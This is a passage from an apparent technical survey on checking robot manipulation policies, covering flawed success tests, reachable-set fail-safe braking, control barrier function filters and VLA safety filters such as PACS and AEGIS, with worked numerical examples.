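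Wan and colleagues describe three systems that differ in what they check about the generated code. Eureka writes reward functions, which score a policy's behavior during training. It trains a policy with each candidate function, ranks the candidates by how well their policies do on a separate task metric, then varies the best one and repeats the process. A reward function that encourages the wrong behavior should rank low. But this works only because somebody has already supplied a trustworthy metric, so Eureka can't create the success predicate for a new task from nothing.

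Code-as-Monitor generates code that checks constraints while the robot works, and checks beforehand that the code runs. This catches a misspelled function name, but it misses a test that wrongly passes an upside-down mug, because that test also runs without errors. ReKep expresses a goal as relations between *keypoints*, which are selected points on objects. For the mug, it might require a point on the base to be just above a point on the shelf. A solver then finds a motion that meets the constraints. Neither system tests whether its constraints match the task. If a robot used the same constraints to plan the motion and to judge the result, a wrong constraint would produce a wrong motion that passed the test.

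Song and colleagues also use a language model, but to find errors in existing tests. The model first writes what the instruction requires, without using the test's code. It then separately describes what the code accepts, and proposes scenes that should fit one description but not the other. A program builds each scene in the simulator and runs the original test. A second model, without access to the code, compares pictures of the scene with the instruction.

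This process found 61 errors across 142 tasks, 40 of them false acceptances and 21 false rejections. The pictures were essential, because the second model threw out about two-thirds of the 183 cases in which the test had behaved as predicted, often because the scene was physically impossible or the result was a reasonable success after all. The check is cheap, at an average of $0.78 per task, and takes 18 minutes on average, but it needs a simulator.

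Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, correcting the errors in the tests changed the verdict for 3.1–5.6% of each policy's attempts and left the ranking of the policies unchanged. The effect on single tasks could be much larger. One policy's success rate at pressing a bell fell from 95% to 20%, because the gripper had often stopped just above the bell and the original test counted that as a press.

### Success rates and safety

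The clause about the glass checks only the final state, so it cannot replace the safety limits. It is unclear whether better policies would make a separate safety verdict unnecessary. Wan and colleagues write that policies that complete more tasks are consistently no safer on benchmarks with separate safety tests, but the benchmarks' original figures are more mixed.

The strongest evidence for their claim comes from simulated kitchens, where Fan and colleagues compared five policies with success rates from 43.1% to 81.9%. Each policy avoided safety violations in about half of its attempts (48.9% to 52.0%), and nearly half of each policy's successes were unsafe. The most successful policy therefore also had the most unsafe successes, which made up 37.7% of all its attempts.

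Huang and colleagues got opposite results on two benchmarks when they compared success rates with violations per opportunity. On LIBERO's tabletop tasks, more successful policies were safer, with a correlation of −0.99 between success and violations. In the simulated kitchens, the correlation was +0.66, but with only five policies this could easily be due to chance. Both teams also found that failed attempts were more dangerous than successful ones. In Fan and colleagues' tests, 58% of failed attempts broke a safety condition, compared with 22% of successful ones.

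A higher success rate may come with better safety on simple tasks, but it is not a substitute for measuring safety. Peng and colleagues found violations in 6–21% of the successful attempts by policies trained on their tasks. In a small test on real hardware, Fan and colleagues judged 4 of 26 successful attempts by a low-cost arm to be unsafe.

The problem may sometimes lie in the task or the safety limits rather than the policy. When moving an object from a counter to a cabinet, even the policy with the lowest violation rate broke a safety condition in 76.7% of its successes. If every policy fails this way, the engineer should first check whether the task can be done within the limits.

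### Testing the predicate itself

An engineer can test the predicate on recorded attempts that people have already judged. Those people need written criteria before they judge, because observers can disagree about whether the same attempt succeeded. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hover with the cup, then put it on the table and tip it over. Two of them called this a failure and one called it a success. They recommend that the person who designed the task write the criteria and that someone else apply them, because this exposes ambiguous wording.

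The recordings should include three groups:

- **Successes** that differ from one another, with the handle pointing in various directions and the mug at both ends of the free spot. Demonstrations alone are too similar to reveal many false rejections.
- **Ordinary failures** from the policy's own attempts, such as a missed grasp or a mug on the floor.
- **Near misses** that somebody stages by hand, each breaking a single clause. Examples are a mug with its base over the edge, a handle caught on a finger, and a good placement next to a glass that has moved 5 cm.

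Suppose the engineer collects 40 successes, 40 ordinary failures and 35 near misses, five for each clause in the table. The original height test accepts all the successes and rejects 38 of the ordinary failures, so its balanced accuracy on those two groups is (100% + 95%) / 2, or 97.5%. That figure leaves out the near misses, and the test wrongly accepts all 35 of them because the mug is high enough in every one. The engineer should therefore report the errors for each group separately. The error rate on staged near misses shows which clauses fail to work, but it does not predict how often the predicate will be wrong in daily use.

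The recordings should start before the arm moves and continue for several seconds after the predicate first becomes true, so they include late falls. They should also contain the real sensor data, because a predicate that works on hand-measured positions may fail on the camera's estimates.

The engineer can then rerun the whole set after every change to a clause or tolerance. Song and colleagues did this with their repaired tests, which had to accept the 1,233 expert demonstration episodes and classify the known counterexamples correctly. When the mug predicate makes a new mistake in use, the engineer should add the recording of it to the set, especially if a policy trains on the predicate's output and could learn to exploit the mistake.

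## Checking the planned motion before it starts

The success test runs after the motion, so it can't prevent damage such as a broken glass. Before the arm moves, a program can check whether the action is possible at all, whether its path respects the joint limits and clears the known obstacles, and whether the arm could still stop in time if somebody reached in. Running the checks in this order saves work, because the early ones need little more than a camera image and can reject a bad action before the program does any heavy computation.

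### Preconditions and feasibility

The planner's description of the placing action lists two preconditions, holding(mug) and empty(spot). The robot can test both with its finger encoders and one image of the shelf. If somebody has put a bowl in the free spot, the robot can look for another place or ask for help.

Both preconditions can be true even when no motion would work. Suppose the gripper holds the mug from above, and the next shelf board is too low for the gripper to fit underneath. *Task and motion planning* programs catch this by looking for a motion for every step of a symbolic plan. If they can't find one for some step, they send the plan back for revision.

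Text2Motion, a system that Wan and colleagues describe, runs a similar test on plans written by a language model. It scores a sequence of skills by whether the robot's policies for those skills could carry it out. On the low shelf, a plan that grasps the mug from above should score worse than one that grasps it from the side. People have to maintain the symbols behind this test by hand, which limits what it covers. If nobody has defined a symbol for a wet shelf, a plan can pass the test and the mug can still slide off.

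### Joint limits and known obstacles

A policy outputs a few target positions, but the arm also has to be safe between them. The program therefore first computes the whole motion through the targets. It can then easily compare each joint's position, speed and acceleration with their limits.

The simplest way to check for collisions with obstacles is to test the arm's planned position at regular intervals, such as every 50 ms. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels 5 cm between tests, far enough to clip the rim of a glass without the check detecting it. Shorter intervals make a missed collision less likely but take more computing time (Brei, Michaux and colleagues, 2023, *Serving Time*).

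A safer method checks the *swept volume*, which is all the space the arm passes through during an interval. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) enclose the sweep of each arm segment in a capsule, a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end. A capsule contains every point within a set radius of a line segment, so the gap between two capsules is the distance between their line segments minus both radii. If the forearm's capsule has a radius of 7 cm, the glass's has a radius of 4 cm and the line segments come within 19 cm of each other, the gap is 8 cm. This is above the 7 cm minimum for the glass, and that minimum already includes the camera error.

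A capsule is always larger than the object inside it. The test may therefore reject a path that would have cleared the glass, but it won't accept one that hits the glass, as long as the camera's error in locating the glass is no larger than assumed.

### Reachable sets and the option to stop

The glass stays where it is, but a hand could be in many places by the time the arm gets to the shelf. The program handles this with reachable sets, which Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, define essentially as follows:

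R(t) = { χ(t; x₀, u, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀, and u(τ) ∈ U, w(τ) ∈ W at all times τ up to t }

Here χ is the state at time t of a system that started at x₀, with inputs u and disturbances w. For the person's hand, X₀ contains every position consistent with the measurement, and U contains every movement up to an assumed maximum speed. For the arm, the program knows the intended motion, and W covers deviations from it. In general, programs can't compute the set of reachable states exactly, so they compute a larger set that is certain to contain it.

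Suppose the camera locates a person's hand to within 4 cm, the measurement is 0.1 s old, and the hand moves at up to 1.6 m/s. In another 0.3 s, the hand could be anywhere within 0.04 + 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.68 m of its measured position. After two seconds, it could be almost anywhere in the work area. If the arm could start only when the whole placement was guaranteed to be free of contact, it would hardly ever start while someone was in the kitchen.

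The check therefore requires only that the arm can always still stop in time. It relies on a *fail-safe trajectory*, a motion that brakes the arm to a stop and that the program has already checked. Every few milliseconds (4 ms in Thumm and Althoff's system), the program goes through these steps:

1. Plan the next short piece of the intended motion, followed by a fail-safe trajectory that starts where the piece ends.
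2. Compute the space the arm will sweep during both parts, and the space the person could reach in the same time.
3. If the two spaces do not overlap in any time interval, carry out the piece and keep the new fail-safe trajectory as the backup.
4. If they overlap, follow the last fail-safe trajectory that passed.

The safety proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe because speed and separation monitoring permits contact with a stopped robot. Suppose the arm has a verified fail-safe trajectory at some step. If the next check passes, the arm carries out a verified piece of motion and has a new verified fail-safe trajectory to follow it. If the check fails, the arm follows the old fail-safe trajectory and stops. Both cases are safe, and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

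The previously checked stop stays valid even if the person has just done something unexpected, because its check covered everything the person could do until the arm came to rest. The arm also uses this stop if the program doesn't finish a new check in time, just as it would if the check had failed.

The proof does not depend on how good the policy is, so a badly trained one would be just as safe around people, though the arm might stand still much of the time. The arm also does not always have to brake to a full stop, because the program keeps planning new pieces of motion and the arm can speed up again as soon as one passes the check.

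Thumm and Althoff tested the method on a simulated arm that was learning by trial and error beside a simulated person. The policy chose a new target up to five times per second, and the program checked the motion 250 times per second. When the targets were random, the arm without the check dangerously hit the person in about 20% of attempts, while the arm with the check never did. Both versions reached the target about 65% of the time. About 10% of the attempts with the check ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, which the rule allows.

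In a second test, the person stood directly in the arm's path. Only the arm with the check learned to go around the person, probably because collisions ended so many of the other arm's attempts early. The person's movements came from one motion recording with small random changes, so the absence of dangerous collisions is fairly weak evidence on its own, and the case for the method depends mainly on the proof and its assumptions.

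### How far away the person must be

A simple formula gives a feel for the distances involved. Assume that the person and the arm move straight toward each other, and that the arm keeps its speed during a reaction time t_r and then brakes evenly for a time t_b. The distance S at which it must start to react is:

S = v_person × (t_r + t_b) + v_robot × t_r + ½ × v_robot × t_b + C

C is an allowance for measurement errors and for body parts that extend beyond the measured point. The table uses illustrative inputs: a person moving at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s and an allowance of 0.15 m. The arm needs 0.3 s to brake from 1.0 m/s, and the slower cases assume the same deceleration.

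| Part of the distance | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the arm stops | 0.64 m | 0.40 m | 0.28 m |
| Arm's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 0.05 m | 0.03 m |
| Arm's movement while braking | 0.15 m | 0.04 m | 0.01 m |
| Allowance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Total | 1.04 m | 0.64 m | 0.46 m |

The person's own movement accounts for most of the distance. Slowing the arm helps mainly because it stops sooner and the person has less time to reach it. Even an arm that barely moves needs 0.31 m, because the person can cover 0.16 m during the reaction time.

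The assumed speed of the person matters just as much. Thumm and Althoff used 2 m/s in 2022, while Thumm and colleagues used 1.6 m/s in 2024, and both papers cite the same ISO standard on approach speeds. At 2 m/s, the distance for the fast arm rises from 1.04 m to 1.20 m. A person grabbing at a falling cup may move faster than either speed.

A reachable-set check can often allow smaller distances than the formula, because it uses the actual direction of the arm's motion and treats each arm segment and body part separately. Thumm and colleagues report that such methods can let a robot keep working with a person about 0.2 m away, provided sensors continuously measure the person's pose.

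If the task allows gentle contact, the program compares the arm's energy with a limit instead of requiring the arm to stop. Thumm and colleagues added a test for whether the arm could clamp the person, since a clamped body part tolerates much less energy. Their program rules out clamping between an arm segment and a wall, for example, if the gap stays wider than the body part or if every point of the segment is moving away from the wall. Römer and colleagues used a limit of 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move and 0.014 joules for a clamped one. Under these limits, an arm whose moving parts act like a 4 kg mass could pass a hand in open space at about 0.36 m/s, but would have to slow to about 0.08 m/s near the side wall of the shelf, where it could clamp the hand.

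### Searching for a motion that passes

A program can also search for a safe motion itself, instead of only checking what a policy proposes. *Reachability-based trajectory design* (RTD), as Wan and colleagues describe it, starts with a family of motions that differ in a few adjustable numbers and all end by braking to a stop. Before the robot runs, a program computes every state the robot could reach while following any of these motions, allowing for tracking error. During operation, the program rules out values that could lead to a collision with the obstacles the sensors detect, and an optimizer chooses the best of the rest. If it finds none, the robot finishes its previous plan and stops.

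Holmes, Kousik and colleagues (2020) adapted RTD to robot arms. They computed a reachable set for each joint in advance, then combined these during operation into a set for the whole arm. Their six-joint arm never crashed in simulation, and it completed a variety of planning tasks on hardware.

The mug adds a difficulty, because a full mug is heavier than an empty one and the same motor commands then produce a different motion. Michaux, Holmes and colleagues (2023), in *Can't Touch This*, address this with ARMOUR, a planner and controller for arms whose exact mass and inertia are unknown. The engineer supplies a range for each value. The controller then keeps every joint within a fixed error of its planned angle, for any values in those ranges. Brei and colleagues, who built on ARMOUR, state the error bound as:

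ε = (1 / K) × √(2V / σ)

K and V are constants that the engineer sets for the controller. σ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the arm's mass matrix, which roughly measures how strongly the arm resists acceleration in the direction where it resists least. ARMOUR widens the planned motion by this error, computes the swept volume and checks it against the obstacles. It also checks that the motors are strong enough to follow the plan.

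In Brei and colleagues' tests, each plan lasted two seconds, and the computer had one second to find the next one. The family of motions had only one adjustable number per joint, which set where the joint would end up. In simulation, each joint ended a plan at most 2.5° from where it started, so the arm advanced in small steps. The test scenes on Michaux, Holmes and colleagues' project page for ARMOUR include reaching from a sink to a cupboard and from one set of shelves to another.

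ARMOUR replaces the learned motion with its own, so the robot may lose the skill it learned from the demonstrations. Römer and colleagues mention RAIL, which combines a learned policy with a reachability-based backup plan. RAIL has so far handled only static obstacles, and its changes to the policy's actions noticeably reduce task success.

### Braking along the learned path

A policy learns mostly from the positions in its demonstrations. If a safety program pushes the arm sideways to avoid a hand, the arm may end up in a position unlike those, and the policy may not be able to continue. Römer and colleagues therefore built PACS, a path-consistent safety filter that changes the arm's speed along its intended path but not the path itself.

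Earlier filters of this kind accepted only a single target, where the arm was supposed to stop. With a policy that outputs action chunks, the arm would have to stop at every target or skip some. PACS instead turns the part of the chunk the robot will use into one smooth trajectory. It adds up the commanded joint changes to get a series of positions, then computes the fastest motion through them within the limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. It then applies the inductive check along this trajectory up to 1,000 times per second. In the hardware tests, the robot used only the first six commands of each chunk, about 0.2 seconds of motion, which left time for up to 200 checks before the next chunk.

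The policy must also work when the robot is slowed down. If it had learned to associate each position with a certain speed, braking would create combinations unlike those it had learned from. The policies on the real robot therefore received camera images and joint angles but no speed measurements.

Römer and colleagues first tested PACS on three simulated tasks while a ball moved around the table as an obstacle. In Lift, the arm picks up a block; in Can, it moves a can to a bin; in Square, it puts a square nut on a peg. The results table shows success rates from 100 attempts per task.

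| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, direct control of the gripper | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| No filter, commands converted to joint motions | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Barrier function | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| PACS, no contact unless stopped | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Comparing the two unfiltered rows with PACS separates the effect of converting the policy's commands from the effect of braking. The simulated policy outputs gripper movements, which the controller in the first row follows directly. PACS works with joint angles, so a program has to convert the commands first. The second row uses the same conversion and trajectory as PACS but never brakes for safety. Römer and colleagues attribute the drop from 0.91 in the first row to 0.70 in the second mostly to small inaccuracies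 in the conversion, which matter most when fitting the nut on the peg. PACS scores 0.69 or 0.72, so the braking itself made little difference. But a team whose policy controls the gripper directly could still lose about 20 percentage points by switching to PACS, unless it improves the conversion.

Using several commands together also helped. A version of the filter that treated each command as a separate target averaged 0.41 without contact and 0.44 with gentle contact.

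The barrier-function method, which changes a command that would bring the arm too close to the obstacle, almost always failed. It used the same conversion to joint motions, so the conversion cannot explain the gap. However, Römer and colleagues tested only one barrier-function design, and it did much better on the real robot.

The hardware tests used a Franka FR3 arm and policies trained on 50 demonstrations per task. The three tasks were the block sorting and feeding described earlier, and taking blocks from a person's moving hand. The measured feeding attempts used a printed face with a cut-out mouth, and a demonstration with a real person followed. Each policy made 30 attempts per condition.

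| Task | Success without PACS | Success with PACS | Time in an unsafe state without PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover with SmolVLA, a small VLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding | 63% | 63% | 85% |

Success differed by at most one attempt out of 30, so PACS had no measurable effect on success in these tests. Every attempt without PACS broke a safety condition at some point, while the team recorded no violations with it. An unsafe state means that the arm could have touched the person with too much energy, given everything the person might have done. The 56% average in the last column therefore doesn't mean that the arm hit somebody 56% of the time.

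In the sorting task, PACS succeeded in 80% of attempts and the barrier function in 43%. The recorded paths show that the barrier function often pushed the gripper outside the area covered by the demonstrations, which supports the explanation about unfamiliar positions. Successful attempts took 32.6 seconds on average with PACS and 35.8 with the barrier function. One safety check took 0.20 ms, and computing a new trajectory took about 5 ms. When nobody was near the robot, the smoother trajectory cut the task time from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds without lowering the success rate.

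PACS keeps the arm on its path, so the arm can wait for a hand to move away but could wait forever if somebody puts a glass in the way. Römer and colleagues leave static and nearly static obstacles to future work. For the mug, the program would still need the separate check against known obstacles, and a way to get a different path from the policy when that check fails.

### What the proof assumes

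All these guarantees hold only if the sensing error and delay stay within a limit. Thumm and colleagues measured people's positions with a motion-tracking system, which is much more reliable than a single kitchen camera. If a cupboard door hides a person's hand from the camera, the program may compute the reachable set from an old position or omit the hand.

The arm must also follow its planned motion to within a known error. Thumm and Althoff's 2022 calculation assumes that the arm follows the plan exactly. The 2024 version and PACS allow for an error but assume its limit without proof. ARMOUR's controller has a proven limit, but the proof depends on σ, which Brei and colleagues estimated by sampling arm positions. A position they didn't sample could have a lower value.

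The method that distinguishes clamping from free contact also requires a model of every surface that could trap someone. It uses body measurements that 95% of people do not exceed, so Thumm and colleagues assume that someone tells the system when an unusually large person works beside the robot. They also assume that people do not actively move into a painful contact.

Finally, the stop itself has to be safe. Stopping is usually safe for an arm bolted to a counter, although the stopped arm can still block somebody's way. A robot that balances on two legs or two wheels may have to keep moving to stay upright, and if its motors freeze mid-step, it can fall on someone. Its fail-safe trajectory would have to end in a stable stance, and the program would have to check the movements that lead there.

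Braking can also make the robot drop what it carries. In the separation example, the arm slows from 1.0 m/s to zero in 0.3 s, a deceleration of 3.3 m/s². Suppose the mug stands loose on a level tray with a friction coefficient of 0.36, the value Brei and colleagues measured in one of their experiments. The mug slides if the tray decelerates faster than 0.36 × 9.81 = 3.5 m/s², so it only just stays in place. Braking in 0.2 s would reduce the separation distance from 1.04 m to 0.83 m, but the deceleration would rise to 5 m/s², and the mug would slide and may spill coffee on the person's hand.

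Brei and colleagues developed WAITR to include the load in the check. It extends ARMOUR with three conditions on the forces between the tray and the object that keep the object from lifting off, sliding or tipping. The conditions apply to the whole planned motion, including the final stop. In 100 simulated trials with the same route planner, WAITR reached the goal 91 times and stopped safely 9 times. ARMOUR reached it 64 times, stopped safely 30 times and broke the load conditions 6 times. On a real arm, ARMOUR steered around both obstacles, but the object slid off the tray. WAITR assumes that the gripper holds the tray firmly, so it would not detect a mug about to slip out of the fingers.

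### Scoring candidate motions with a learned model

An action chunk can pass every safety check and still be useless, for example if it moves the gripper slowly to the wrong side of the mug. In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reject such chunks before the robot executes them. The model receives the instruction, the camera images, the robot's joint readings and a proposed chunk of five actions. It outputs a probability that the chunk is acceptable and an estimate of how much it would help.

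Sun and colleagues took the training labels from simulated attempts by a policy that was learning by trial and error. A second network estimated how much each chunk improved the prospects of success. The researchers lowered this estimate if a collision or a dropped object soon followed, and labeled chunks below a threshold as invalid. On separate test data, the model accepted 2.0% of the invalid chunks and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones, a balanced accuracy of about 96.5%. These figures measure agreement with labels that are partly a network's estimates, not how often an accepted chunk causes a collision.

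Sun and colleagues then connected the model to a VLA that generates a new chunk whenever the last one fails, up to five chunks in total. Over 10,000 attempts in each of four groups of LIBERO tasks, the average success rate rose from 30.8% to 37.6%. Choosing randomly among several chunks did not consistently help, so the improvement came from the scores. All of these tests were in simulation, and the results cover success rates and speed, not collisions.

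The model is also slow compared with a reachable-set check. Scoring a chunk took 184 ms on average, long enough for a person moving at 1.6 m/s to cover almost 30 cm. The extra attempts helped raise the total computing time per step from 614 to 1,098 ms.

Pre-VLA also uses its scores differently from a fail-safe method. The system does not check the first 20 steps of an attempt, to avoid blocking preparatory movements. If all five chunks fail, it carries out the one with the highest estimated benefit. This keeps a simulated task going, but it is the wrong default for an arm next to a person. A kitchen robot could still use the scores to choose which chunk to test first, then run the reachable-set check on it and brake if the chunk fails.

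## Correcting unsafe commands while the robot moves

A *safety filter* is a program between the policy and the motors that passes, changes or replaces each command to keep the robot in the safe set. A filter that only brakes keeps the arm on its path, so it cannot help when that path comes too close to the glass. Other safety filters can also change the direction of the motion.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

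Suppose the gripper is moving straight toward the glass and must stay at least 5 cm away from it. If d is the distance in meters, the remaining margin is h = d − 0.05. A simple filter limits the speed of approach v to a multiple of this margin:

v ≤ γ × (d − 0.05)

The engineer chooses the gain γ. With a gain of 2 per second and a distance of 0.15 m, the limit is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 m/s. If the policy commands 0.30 m/s, the filter sends 0.20 m/s to the motors. The filter does not change a command of 0.10 m/s or any command that moves the gripper away from the glass.

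The limit falls to 0.10 m/s at a distance of 10 cm, 0.02 m/s at 6 cm and zero at 5 cm. If the gripper always moves at the limit, the margin after t seconds is the starting margin times e^(−γt). A starting margin of 10 cm shrinks to 1.4 cm after one second. The margin keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

The margin h in this example is a *control barrier function*. Such a function is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and in every safe state the robot has at least one command that satisfies

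dh/dt ≥ −γh

For a gripper that moves straight toward the glass, dh/dt is −v, which gives the speed limit above. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and the condition prevents it from falling further, so the robot cannot leave the set. As Wan and colleagues point out, the proof therefore covers every motion that the robot's model permits, not only the planned motions that a program has analyzed. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that this lets a program test each state separately instead of reasoning about every possible trajectory.

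A real gripper can move in several directions, so the filter picks the allowed command u that is nearest to the policy's command:

minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

If the policy commands 0.30 m/s toward the glass and 0.10 m/s upward, the filter cuts the speed toward the glass to 0.20 m/s and leaves the upward speed unchanged. Each further obstacle adds a condition that the command must meet. A typical filter finds the corrected command by solving a *quadratic program*, a kind of optimization problem that a computer can solve in milliseconds when it is this small.

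A higher gain makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. With a gain of 10, the filter allows a command of 0.30 m/s until the gripper is 8 cm from the glass, and the arm must then slow down at 3 m/s². With a gain of 30, it allows the command until 6 cm, and the arm would have to slow down at 9 m/s². The arm in the earlier separation example brakes at 3.3 m/s², so it would need more than 13 mm to stop but have only 10 mm. The formula leaves out this braking limit, as if the arm could change speed instantly. An engineer can build the arm's speed into the barrier function, but Wang and colleagues note that limits on the commands make these functions harder to design.

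### What happens between two corrections

The proof also assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, whereas a real filter does so at fixed intervals. For example, with a gain of 30, one correction every 0.05 s and a remaining margin of 9 mm, the filter permits a speed of 30 × 0.009 = 0.27 m/s. The gripper keeps this speed until the next correction and travels 13.5 mm, which takes it 4.5 mm past the limit even though the command met the condition when the filter checked it.

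In this simple case, each step multiplies the margin by 1 − γΔt, where Δt is the time between corrections. Here that factor is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so a 9 mm margin becomes −4.5 mm. The gripper stays within the limit if γΔt is at most 1, so a filter that runs 20 times per second needs a gain γ of 20 or less. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) includes this restriction in its condition through a setting between 0 and 1, which limits the share of the margin that the robot may use up in one step.

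A lower gain is not always enough, because the distance may change unevenly within a step. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) therefore tightens the condition by an extra margin. The margin in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) grows with the time step, and the paper proves that the system then stays safe between corrections too. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead accepts small violations and bounds their size, which shrinks with faster sampling. For the glass, an engineer can add a few millimeters to the 5 cm. A few millimeters isn't enough for a person's hand, which at 1.6 m/s can move 8 cm in 0.05 s.

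### Whether failure is still avoidable

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* takes the arm's limited braking into account from the start. It computes a safety value V for each state x of the robot:

V(x) = the highest achievable value, over all possible commands, of the smallest future margin

The margin here is again the distance to the glass minus 5 cm. Suppose the gripper is 18 cm from the glass, so its current margin is 13 cm. If it is approaching at 1.0 m/s and can only brake, it needs 15 cm to stop and will come within 3 cm of the glass, so V is −2 cm. At 0.5 m/s it stops in just under 4 cm, so V is about +9 cm. Only the slower gripper can still stay at least 5 cm from the glass. For a real arm, the calculation would also include swerving.

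The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set, because from any other state no command can prevent a violation. A filter can therefore pass every command until V drops to zero, and then switch to the command that raises V fastest. This interferes with the policy as little as possible, but Wang and colleagues warn that the robot may move erratically if the policy keeps driving it back to the boundary. A barrier filter corrects earlier and more smoothly.

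The main difficulty is computing V. The classical method stores its value at each point on a grid of states. With 50 grid points per quantity, a system described by one position and one speed needs 2,500 entries. A typical research arm, with seven joint angles and seven joint speeds, would need about 6 × 10²³. Wang and colleagues recommend the grid method only for systems with few dimensions and a known formula for their motion.

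### Planning a few steps ahead

At each step, a *predictive safety filter* searches for a short sequence of commands that stays close to the policy's plan and keeps every predicted state within the limits. The robot carries out the first command, and the filter searches again from the new state. This avoids computing a safe set in advance. Like a fail-safe trajectory, the sequence should end in a state where the robot can remain safe, such as a standstill.

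Looking ahead helps when there are several ways around an obstacle. A policy that could pass the glass on either side might favor the right even though a bowl now blocks it. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) tested a filter for such cases on a simulated car with four parking spots. The filter searches for a safe path that is likely under the policy's whole range of options, while a conventional version follows only the most likely option. When a wall blocked that option, the conventional filter stopped the car safely but never parked it in 50 attempts. The new filter had 100 attempts at each of two look-ahead times, half of them with the wall. It parked the car in 98 attempts when looking one second ahead and 99 when looking two seconds ahead, with no collisions.

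Those figures may not apply to an arm, because the simulated car could stop within a single 0.1 s step. The search also finds only the best plan near its starting guess, so it may miss a better one. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) notes that in practice, sensor noise and effects missing from the model often leave no plan that meets all the limits.

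### What a neural network loses

For a whole arm, engineers often train a neural network to approximate the barrier function or the safety value. The network can handle many more dimensions than a grid, but the proof of safety no longer holds unless somebody verifies the network separately. If the true value is −2 cm and the network outputs +1 cm, the filter passes a command even though the arm can no longer avoid the glass.

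If someone could prove that the network's error never exceeds 3 cm, the filter could require an output of at least 3 cm, just as an engineer tightens a limit to allow for sensor error. A low average error on test data does not give such a bound, because one large error near the edge of the safe set can cause a collision. Wan and colleagues describe a theorem by Tan and colleagues that extends the guarantee to approximate value functions whose error is small enough, and measures for checking a learned function against it. A network can also imitate a barrier filter directly from camera images, as Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) demonstrated on a wheeled robot in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, but the evidence for its safety is then only empirical.

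### AEGIS and the limits of one-step corrections

A barrier filter needs the position and shape of each obstacle, but a VLA works from images and outputs only commands. AEGIS, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *VLSA*, uses a separate vision system to supply this information. At the start of an attempt, a vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the one object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector locates that object in the image, and depth cameras provide points on its surface. AEGIS then fits the smallest *ellipsoid* (a stretched sphere) around these points and uses another ellipsoid for the gripper. The barrier function is the distance between the two ellipsoids, and the filter corrects the policy's commands 20 times per second with a gain of 10. By the rule above, each step can use up at most about half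 of the remaining margin.

To test the filter, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from 16 of the LIBERO tasks. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target object and another with an obstacle in the arm's path. Each version has 50 attempts, for 1,600 in total. The policy was π0.5, a successor of π0. When AEGIS controlled only the gripper's position, it raised the share of attempts without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9%. The success rate also rose, from 50.9% to 68.1%, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked the obstacle to where it blocked the task.

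The results were weaker when the policy also controlled the gripper's rotation. Collision avoidance rose from 17.1% to 68.9% and success from 57.8% to 67.5%, but on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues found that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, the same problem that affected the barrier function in the PACS tests.

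A filter that corrects one command at a time can also leave the robot stuck. If the glass stands directly between the gripper and the free spot, the policy keeps commanding the gripper forward and the filter keeps slowing it down. The safe command closest to the policy's command is then to stand almost still, although a small detour would get the gripper to the free spot.

Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, added such a detour. When the planned chunk would hit an obstacle, their program sets waypoints to the left or right of it and one more where the arm should rejoin its path. The optimization then favors safe commands that lead to the next waypoint. On SafeLIBERO, collision avoidance rose from 64.69% with AEGIS to 69.06%, and collision-free success from 47.19% to 49.69%. The percentages suggest 80 attempts for each of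 the four groups of tasks, so the gain in collision-free success would be eight attempts out of 320, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) instead corrects the whole chunk while the policy is still generating it. π0.5 starts a chunk from random numbers and refines it in ten rounds. After each round, a program predicts where all ten commands would take the gripper and changes them as little as needed to satisfy the barrier condition along the whole path. The policy refines the corrected version in the next round, so the path can start to bend well before the obstacle.

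This method avoided collisions in 82.8% of attempts and succeeded in 81.6%. On the longest tasks it succeeded in 76.75%, compared with 43.75% for AEGIS. However, English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator. The AEGIS figures in their comparison match those Hu and colleagues obtained with positions estimated from images, so part of the advantage may come from better position data rather than the filter. The method also took about 14% more steps than AEGIS.

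### Obstacles that move

AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, at the start, so its ellipsoid stays in the old position if somebody moves the glass. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a filter called KNOWS that updates the positions of all objects at every step. The program still has to tell obstacles from the object the arm should grasp, and calling a vision-language model 20 times per second to do this would be far too slow.

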